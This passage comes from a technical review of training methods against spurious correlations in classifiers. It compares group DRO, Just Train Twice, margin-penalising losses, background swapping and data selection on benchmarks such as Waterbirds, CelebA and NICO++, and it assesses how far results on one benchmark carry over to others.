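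Some groups remain harder to learn than others when the classes are equal in size. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread along the direction of greatest variation. After class balancing, minority groups almost always had a wider spread than the majority group of the same class, which could make the minority groups harder to classify. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because small samples tend to exaggerate the largest spread when the features have many dimensions.

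### What these methods cost

In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Its 93.5% average on Waterbirds is lower than the 95.0% of a rule that uses only the background, because using the background raises the weighted average. ERM is the better choice for average accuracy if birds will appear in the same proportions as in training, but worst-group accuracy matters more if the proportions are unknown or may change.

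Group labels are much easier to get for some datasets than for others. The Waterbirds labels are known from how the images were made, and a simple word search can find the negations in MultiNLI. In medical images, an expert might have to inspect every scan. The labels also matter for choosing settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. Someone who has group labels only for training therefore loses much of the benefit.

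A more basic requirement is that somebody must already know which attribute is spurious, and this is often the hardest part in practice.

### When the groups are wrong

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with imperfect groups. They replaced gender, the spurious attribute, with a related one, whether the person is wearing lipstick. They also added four other attributes, which were glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. These five attributes and the hair-colour label define 2⁶ = 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong L2 penalty.

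Group DRO can therefore still work when the group labels include irrelevant attributes and an inexact substitute for the spurious one. But lipstick is closely related to gender in photographs of celebrities, so the test does not show what happens when nobody has thought of the spurious attribute.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. It tried several ways of grouping the examples in four datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments, with both group DRO and resampling. Some groupings improved on the baseline of training without groups, but others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

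Groups can also be too coarse, even when their labels are correct. Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions, but not against changes within a group. Jo and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared lost accuracy when the species of waterbirds on land differed between training and test. Their own method, which also allows for some change within each group, did better than group DRO on this version and on the original images with corrected labels.

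Wrong class labels are another risk for methods that concentrate on high losses, because a mislabelled example has a high loss as long as the model predicts its true class. *Contextures* (2025) reports an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with two methods related to group DRO that give more weight to individual examples with high losses. Both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated strongly during training. Group DRO should be less sensitive to wrong labels because it averages the loss over a group, but in a group of 56 images a few of them can still raise the average noticeably.

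### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have generally confirmed that group labels help, but often by less than first reported. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, group DRO reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, seven points above their ERM baseline but nine points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. When they removed the 240 counterexamples from the training set, group DRO's accuracy fell to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%. The two remaining groups are the same as the two classes, so group DRO can only balance the classes.

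*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares ERM, balanced subsampling, group DRO and two other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, applying each only to the last layer, on top of the same frozen features. ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% depending on the setting, and the averages for the other methods ranged from 63% to 95%. Some scores differed greatly from published ones, but the two are not directly comparable, because the published results mostly come from different features and test sets and the study excluded 33 of its 200 runs for low accuracy. Still, the wide ranges suggest that the network and its features can matter as much as the choice of method.

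It may be enough to retrain only the last layer on weighted data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) does this with a separate weight for each training example. It reports higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO with fewer group labels, and an average gain of one point over the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues.

Lowering the group loss does not always improve predictions. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a language model assigned codes and sub-codes to text. A standard form of distributionally robust training reduced the average group loss, but compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A version with more stable group weights raised both scores by 1.1 points.

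Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO with far fewer counterexamples than Waterbirds has. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 and 2, respectively, in each minority group. They applied group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, to compare it with other correction methods. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of nine cases, but by very different amounts. On tissue slides where the hospital was the spurious attribute, it rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version of the dataset and from 42.1% to 75.6% in another. On hair colour in CelebA, the gains were less than three percentage points, and in one test on smiling faces accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

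When a minority group has only two validation images, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it very hard to choose the best settings or stopping time. Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiments with group labels they inferred by clustering maps of the image regions each network relied on. On one dataset of artificial images, group DRO's average accuracy across groups was 64.2% with these imperfect labels and 61.3% with the true ones. They attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection.

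## Trials of remedies that do without group labels in training

Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling require someone to record the background of every training image. Researchers have tried to avoid this work by using a model's errors to guess which images are counterexamples, by changing the loss, or by changing the training data. Most of these methods still use group labels in the validation set, and on some datasets they lose much of their advantage without those labels.

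### Guessing the counterexamples from errors

Just Train Twice relies on the fact that a network with limited training misclassifies counterexamples far more often than majority examples. Liu and colleagues run it in four steps:

1. Train a network with plain ERM for T epochs, stopping before it fits all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. These form the error set.
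3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new network on this larger set, again with plain ERM.

With λ = 1, the method reduces to ERM. T, λ, the learning rate and the L2 penalty all need tuning.

About half of the error set on Waterbirds consists of waterbirds on water. Although these images are not counterexamples, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them. The extra copies of these images probably help offset the general shortage of waterbirds. Some of the images may also act partly like counterexamples, since the water behind the birds is hard to make out in the examples on Liu and colleagues' conference slides.

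It hardly matters which individual images the first network gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86%. Just Train Twice therefore seems to work as a rough form of group reweighting.

It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, this closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy fell, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

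The error set should not change too often. Liu and colleagues compared their method with CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. CVaR DRO reached 75.9% accuracy on Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that fraction at different points in training, compared with 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues recomputed their error set every 10 epochs, accuracy fell to 77.1%, but when they recomputed it every 50 epochs, accuracy was 88.6%. Presumably, frequent updates remove the extra weight from counterexamples as soon as the new network fits them.

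Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains two networks side by side. The first concentrates on easy examples. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's influence by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The second network weights each example by the first network's share of their combined loss. A waterbird on land with a loss of 2 in the first network and 0.5 in the second gets a weight of 0.8, while a landbird on land with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 gets 0.17. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this method reached 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA.

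Correct-n-Contrast also starts from an ERM network's predictions, but uses them to shape the features of a second network. As Puli and colleagues describe it, the second network learns similar representations for two examples that share a label but seem to belong to different groups, such as a puffin at sea and a puffin in a forest.

Pseudo-labelling predicts the groups directly. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a model on a small set of group labels and then runs group DRO on the groups it predicts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) keeps the predicted probabilities instead of assigning each image to a single group. If the model gives a 70% probability that a landbird's background is land, the image counts as 0.7 of a landbird on land and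 0.3 of a landbird on water.

This probabilistic version reached 91.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 89.0% for Spread Spurious Attribute and 90.7% for group DRO with the true labels. The difference from group DRO is well within the variation between runs. Pseudo-labelling probably works well here because forest and water are easy to tell apart, so a small labelled set is enough to recover most of the groups.

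### When the guess is wrong

A first network that has memorised the counterexamples makes no errors on them. After the 300 epochs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the error set would be empty and Just Train Twice would repeat ERM. Liu and colleagues tried training the first network on Waterbirds for 20 to 100 epochs and got good results only between about 40 and 60. Stopping too early also made the error set less informative.

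Correct-n-Contrast has the same weakness. Its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 88.5%, but it scored 68.0% when Puli and colleagues ran it, below their ERM baseline of 70.8%. They attribute the difference to the first network, which needs an unusually strong weight decay of about 1 to rely on the background without overfitting.

The guess also assumes that the network learns the spurious feature early. If the network learns it slowly or uses it little, the early errors will mostly be examples that are difficult for other reasons. SPARE, which clusters examples by a network's outputs after one or two epochs, depends on the same assumption. Among the datasets of Liu and colleagues, MultiNLI comes closest to this situation, because few of its sentences contain a negation word. The group on which ERM did worst was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data,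 compared with 15.9 times on Waterbirds. The gain from Just Train Twice was also smaller on MultiNLI, at less than five points.

Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a mislabelled example can look just like a counterexample. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong at random, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". A network that relies on the background would predict "landbird" for these images and for the roughly 50 real waterbirds on land that still had the right label. Both groups would count as errors, so giving more weight to errors would mostly teach the network wrong labels.

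Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested this by flipping training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
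| Optimal-transport reweighting | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to examples that the ERM network gets wrong, loses 30 points at 10% label noise. Group DRO is given the true backgrounds, but label noise still harms it, since landbirds on land mislabelled as waterbirds would fall into the same group as real waterbirds on land.

The method of Jo and colleagues weights training images without using errors. It uses the features of a pretrained network to compare each training image with reference images of the same class, which are validation images from the two minority groups. Optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points must be moved to match another, turns these comparisons into a score for each image. Images that match the reference better get more weight in a single run of ERM. On average, waterbirds on land got about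 10 times the weight they would have under ordinary ERM, and landbirds on land about 0.3 times. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because its features are still far from those of real waterbirds on land. However, the method needs correct class and group labels for the reference images.

The mislabelled landbirds in the standard Waterbirds dataset are a poor test of this problem. Most of them are shown on water, so a network that relies on the background predicts the same wrong label.

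### A loss that penalises large margins

Puli and colleagues change the loss, so they do not need to guess which examples are counterexamples. Their theorem on uniform margins suggested that a network should rely less on the spurious feature if training discourages large differences between margins. They tested four losses that do this. The simplest is spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed in their work on gradient starvation:

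ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ·m²

Here m is the example's margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logistic part always falls as the margin grows, while the penalty rises. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18, where it equals 0.41.

Suppose a network relies on the background and has a margin of 10 for landbirds on land but 3 for landbirds on water. The logistic loss is below 0.05 for both, so further training would change little. Under spectral decoupling, the losses are 10.0 and 0.95. The background raises the first margin and lowers the second, so relying on it less brings them closer together. A large network can also even out the margins by memorising details, so spectral decoupling favours using the bird but does not guarantee it.

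When the validation set had group labels, the four losses achieved worst-group accuracies between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ERM. On CelebA they achieved between 79.4% and 82.8%, compared with 72.8% for ERM. These gains are smaller than the best gains from methods that guess the groups, but the losses add no training time. An epoch on Waterbirds took about one minute with these losses, compared with six minutes for Just Train Twice and eight for Correct-n-Contrast.

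The same idea may explain part of the wide range in ERM scores. Puli and colleagues compared two ERM runs on CelebA, and the one with a higher learning rate and weight decay scored 20 points higher on the worst group. At its best epoch, that run's loss was about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples. They suggest that such settings make training too unstable for the margins to grow large, which has much the same effect as a penalty.

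### Changing the training data

One way to keep the background from misleading a network is to show it each bird on many backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer first train a small network to find the bird, using 287 images in which someone has marked the bird's position on a coarse grid. They then cut every bird out of the training images and fill in the holes. When training the classifier, they resize, shift and rotate the birds and paste them onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

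Background swapping gave a worst-group accuracy of about 93% with the standard training set, compared with 74.9% for ERM. Without the 240 counterexamples, it still gave 92.2%, while ERM fell to 33.4% and last-layer retraining fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. Background swapping is one of the few remedies that do not depend on counterexamples in the training data, because swapping backgrounds creates them. General-purpose augmentation, which involved blending images, pasting patches of one image into another and altering colours, did much worse, giving 74.3% with the counterexamples and 15.9% without them.

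The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little. Even filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points, while missing part of the bird lowered it much more. But this method has an advantage on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by pasting birds onto other backgrounds. The method also requires knowing in advance that the background is the problem.

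Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate new images without naming the spurious attribute. They cluster the images of each class using the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, and fine-tune an image generator to produce images from each cluster. They generate as many images as the training set contains, giving small clusters a larger share than they have in the original data. After training a classifier on the real and generated images, they refit its final layer on a separate set of generated images, balanced across clusters.

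ERM scored 73.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 44.6% in CelebA, and the full method scored 89.5% and 85.7%. Luo and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Waterbirds:

| Training data | Final layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ERM | 73.2% |
| Original plus generic generated images | ERM | 70.5% |
| Original plus images from the clusters | ERM | 77.5% |
| Original | Refitted on balanced generated images | 85.9% |
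| Original plus images from the clusters | Refitted on balanced generated images | 89.5% |

Most of the gain comes from refitting the final layer, which is consistent with the evidence that ERM features already contain information about the bird. The extra training images add a few points, but only if they come from the clusters. The networks were also pretrained on far more images than Waterbirds contains, so this does not test what a model can learn from the 4,795 training images alone.

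In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) change the features instead of the images. They calculate the average feature vector of each class in a trained ERM network, and presume that examples closer to another class's average than to their own are counterexamples. For each class, the midpoint between the average of these counterexamples and the average of the remaining examples estimates where the class would be if the backgrounds were balanced. The method then rescales each feature to pull examples towards that midpoint, and refits the classifier on equal numbers from both sets. It reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, and the calculation takes only seconds.

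Li and colleagues prove that their method for finding counterexamples works in an idealised model if (2ρ − 1)·B² > 1, where ρ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label and B is the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. If the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, it has to be at least about 5% larger than the core feature. If it is smaller than that, the classifier labels the counterexamples correctly and the method cannot find them.

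### Selecting a small training set

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, studied which images to keep when computing time allows training on only a small part of a dataset. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image features into many separate visual patterns, or "concepts". Their method picks images one at a time to maximise the sum over all concepts of log(1 + support), where support is how strongly the concept appears across the selected images. Raising a concept's support from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to this sum, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds only 0.01, so the method favours images with rare concepts. It also favours images that resemble others in the dataset, to avoid selecting mostly unusual images.

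The method needs no group labels to pick images, but it picks many more counterexamples than chance would. In a 10% subset of Waterbirds, about 480 images, they made up 18.8% of the selection, compared with 4.0% in a random one. To check whether this alone explained the improvement, Zhang and colleagues built other subsets with the same number of images from each group:

| 10% subset | Counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy |
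|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Random, same group sizes as the method | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Easy images, same group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Difficult images, same group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% |
| Full method | 18.8% | 68.6% |

Matching the group sizes recovered 11.4 of the 16.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other 4.9 to more varied images within each group. With three runs per subset and 642 test images in the smallest groups, the evidence for this is suggestive, not conclusive. The 12-point difference between easy and difficult images is stronger evidence that the choice of images within a group matters.

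This seems to conflict with Just Train Twice, where exchanging images within groups made almost no difference. But Just Train Twice keeps every image and only changes which ones it repeats, whereas here the network never sees the other 90%. An image's difficulty is also not a reliable sign of its usefulness. One standard selection method keeps images that a network learns and later forgets, and its subset contained only 5.0% counterexamples and gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.6%.

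Training on a selected subset of the images saved computing time but did not beat training on all of them. ERM on the full dataset scored 80.1%, and training on the method's best subset, which kept 70% of the images, scored 79.8%.

### Where group labels are still needed

The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the ERM baseline that each paper used:

| Method | Scores from | ERM | Method | Group labels still needed |
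|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | Validation, for tuning |
| Just Train Twice | Puli and colleagues | 70.8% | 71.7% | Validation, for tuning |
| Learning from Failure | Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 78.0% | Validation, for tuning |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Puli and colleagues | 70.8% | 68.0% | Validation, for tuning |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Ghosal and Li | 63.2% | 89.0% | Validation, for predicting groups and tuning |
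| Probabilistic group DRO | Ghosal and Li | 63.2% | 91.0% | Validation, for predicting groups and tuning |
| Optimal-transport reweighting | Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.9% | Validation, for the reference images |
| Spectral decoupling | Puli and colleagues | 70.8% | 80.5% | Validation, for tuning |
| Background swapping | Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | about 93% | None, but validation backgrounds are balanced |
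| Generated images | Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 89.5% | None |
| Clustering of features | Li and colleagues | 72.6% | 91.1% | None, but validation backgrounds are balanced |
| Data selection, 10% of images | Zhang and colleagues | 52.3% (random 10%) | 68.6% | Apparently for choosing one setting |

The baselines differ too much to rank the methods by improvement. Some appear to come from earlier papers, since Li and colleagues report the same ERM scores on Waterbirds and CelebA as Liu and colleagues. Careful tuning of ERM can achieve much of the same effect as these methods. The best ERM network in Idrissi and colleagues' trials scored 85.5%, about one point below Just Train Twice.

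Published comparisons can obscure a method's need for group labels in validation. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice among the methods that use no such labels, although its score of 86.7% comes from tuning on them. Their own method learns its feature changes from the validation images without labels, but it benefits from the balanced backgrounds in those images.

A few labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images. With a twentieth, which includes only about seven waterbirds on land, it fell to 76.0%, while the probabilistic version of group DRO reached 89.2%.

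The problem is much harder when the validation data has no group labels either. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. Selecting by average accuracy favoured weaker regularisation and longer training, and reweighting stops working under those conditions.

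Puli and colleagues repeated this kind of test with ERM and their own losses included. They chose settings and stopping times by class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which requires only class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs:

| Method | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without |
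|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |

Once the labels are removed, Just Train Twice does worse than ERM on both CelebA and CivilComments. On CivilComments, its accuracy falls from 69.9% to 53.4%, compared with 60.7% for ERM. Accuracy also drops with the four margin losses, but they keep most of their gain over ERM. On CelebA they stay between 70.3% and 76.7%, at least 12 points above ERM, perhaps because they have no first network that can be stopped at the wrong time.

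Just Train Twice's score on Waterbirds did not change, but this is weak evidence that the method can do without group labels. The validation backgrounds are balanced, so counterexamples count for half of the class-balanced accuracy. Liu and colleagues weight test accuracy by the training proportions. If they weighted their validation average the same way, counterexamples counted for only 5% of it, which would explain why their Waterbirds score fell so much. CelebA's validation set is skewed, so its results are a better guide to what happens when the groups are unknown.

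## Comparing benchmarks: how far a Waterbirds result carries over

Researchers developed and compared many of these remedies on Waterbirds, but people who want to use them usually have a different dataset. They need to know whether the methods that do well on Waterbirds will also do well on their own data. One way to find out is to run the same methods on many datasets and compare the results.

### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

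Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. (They are not the team that developed SPARE.) For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then ran the best one with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models in total.

Besides spurious correlation, they distinguish three ways in which the training data can differ from the test data:

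- attribute imbalance, where some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training;
- class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others in training;
- attribute generalisation, where the test set contains attribute values that never occur in training.

Waterbirds combines a spurious correlation with both kinds of imbalance, and the correlation is unusually strong. On a scale from 0 (label and attribute are independent) to 1 (each determines the other), Waterbirds scores 0.67. CelebA scores 0.11, and no other dataset for which the correlation could be measured scores above 0.13.

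In the hardest setting, without any group labels, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 59.9%, averaged over the 12 datasets. Last-layer retraining reached 66.2%, and CRT, a similar method that refits the final classifier on class-balanced samples, reached 66.1%. Just Train Twice was about the same as ERM, at 60.1%. The gain from last-layer retraining came entirely from Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays. On the other eight datasets, it did slightly worse than ERM on average.

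Yang and colleagues also balanced the data for only one part of the network at a time. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM:

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The finding that ERM learns adequate features but weights them badly therefore carries over from Waterbirds to other datasets with spurious correlations and to datasets with class imbalance, but not to datasets with the other two kinds of shift.

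Their results on model selection are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues. When they chose the stopping point by accuracy on the worse class, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower than with the best possible choice. The gap was 10.2 points when they used overall accuracy instead. On CelebA, the two gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

Worst-group accuracy can also rise while precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, falls. On CelebA, group DRO trained with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision of any class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%.

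### Waterbirds and NICO++

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used these published scores to test whether the same methods do best on different benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation r between the methods' worst-group accuracies. If r is 1, the scores on one benchmark predict those on the other perfectly, and if r is 0, there is no linear relationship.

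In the setting with group labels, which has scores for 19 methods on Waterbirds, the correlation (r) between scores on Waterbirds and CelebA is about 0.38. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or dim light, is about −0.15. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, and the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7%.

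Bell and colleagues reject saturation as an explanation. If every method scored close to the maximum on one benchmark, small random differences would determine the ranking, but the scores are spread about equally widely on both benchmarks. The standard deviation across methods is 6.2 points on Waterbirds, where the mean is 78.4%, and 5.8 points on NICO++, where the mean is 37.8%.

This rules out a ceiling effect, but not noise. Two methods, last-layer retraining and a variant of CRT, account for about two thirds of the variance on NICO++. With only 19 methods, an r of −0.15 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to +0.3, and leaving out last-layer retraining changes r to +0.18. The correlation with CelebA also depends heavily on one method, MMD, which makes the feature distributions of different groups more alike. MMD scored 24.4% on CelebA, and without it r rises from 0.38 to 0.70.

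The worst-group scores on NICO++ are unreliable. The dataset has 360 combinations of object and context, with at most 50 test images each. At 40% accuracy, 50 images give a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the reported score is the lowest of hundreds of such measurements. Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, because CRT scored exactly 33.3% in all three of its runs without group labels, which is impossible with 50. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods, the best one on NICO++ was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. It had tied for 15th of 19 in the earlier scores. The two studies chose their settings differently, but a ranking that changes this much on one dataset is weak evidence of whether rankings agree across datasets.

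Last-layer retraining probably did poorly on NICO++ because the dataset provides at most 25 validation images per group for refitting the final layer. Average accuracy also fell, from 84.5% with ERM to 75.6%, which suggests that the new final layer had too little data to separate 60 classes. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, so that last-layer retraining balanced only the classes, it was the best method on both Waterbirds and NICO++. In that setting, r is about +0.39.

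### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues then ran 22 methods, with group labels, to test which benchmarks are useful for comparing remedies. They added two datasets as checks. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, and the continent is so hard to recognise that a model can hardly use it as a shortcut.

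They set three requirements for a benchmark. ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, which they measure by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. The benchmark must also distinguish between methods, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Finally, it must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, which is called convergent validity.

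The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues argue that the strength of the correlation is not enough, because a model that sees only greyscale images cannot use colour, however closely colour follows the label. They therefore compare a reweighted model with an ERM model on the worst test group:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model) ]

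A large K means that discouraging a model from using the spurious feature helps a lot. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds. If this is an average per image, as its small size suggests, the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that ERM gives it. As expected, K rose with a stronger correlation or with noise blurring the birds, and fell with noise in the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values.

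Convergent validity is then the rate at which agreement between benchmarks falls as their K values move apart:

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups (ERM) | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
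| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Waterbirds passes all three and shares the highest convergent validity with Citybirds. That is partly because the two contain the same birds in groups of the same size, so their agreement is a weak test.

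The verdict on MultiNLI is doubtful. Bell and colleagues say that K values from image and language models are not comparable, yet MultiNLI's score seems to depend on such comparisons, because CivilComments is the only other text dataset. MultiNLI's negative K is also hard to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the dataset from 66.8% to 76.0%.

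Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds. They argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark because it relies on annotators sorting people into two genders by appearance.

### Choosing a method for a new dataset

They advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on it. A simpler alternative is to choose the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks, which is resampling, where each group is drawn from equally often. If the invalid benchmarks are included, group DRO has the best average instead.

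They tested this advice by treating each dataset in turn as new. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets. The method from the closest benchmark was at least as good as both on five of eight, but the differences were typically small. Across those eight datasets, the closest-benchmark rule scored about 0.3 points higher than always using group DRO. It scored 0.5 points lower than always using resampling, mainly because of MetaShift, where the rule selected a method that scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling. The results support resampling as a default more clearly than they support matching datasets by K.

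### More classes, more groups and slower features

Waterbirds and CelebA share properties that could make them easier than other datasets. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, point out that both have only two classes and four groups, and that networks learn their spurious features very early in training. A later revision of the paper introduced two datasets to test harder cases.

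SpuCoAnimals contains ordinary photographs in four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs) and eight groups. Landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. SpuCoSun reverses the roles in Waterbirds, so the label is the type of scene and the spurious feature is an object added by an image generator. It has four classes and 16 groups, and the matching object appears in 98.5% of the images in each class.

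SpuCoSun has two versions. In the fast one, the added object for a class is always of the same kind, such as a golf ball. In the slow one it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, which takes a network longer to learn, though still less time than the scene. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
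| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group resampling | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The slower feature harms ERM less, but it makes counterexamples harder to find from a network's early behaviour. Just Train Twice and SPARE, which rely on that behaviour, do worse. Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods that guess the groups do poorly in general. But EIIL, which searches for the grouping that most exposes a network's reliance on the spurious feature, does slightly better on the slow version and matches group DRO there.

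They also compared eight remedies with ERM on five datasets, including UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods, and the average gap between overall and worst-group accuracy for all eight remedies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
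| Classes, groups | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 8 | 4, 8 | 4, 16 |
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group resampling | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Average gap, eight remedies | 6.9 points | 3.4 points | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 15.1 points |

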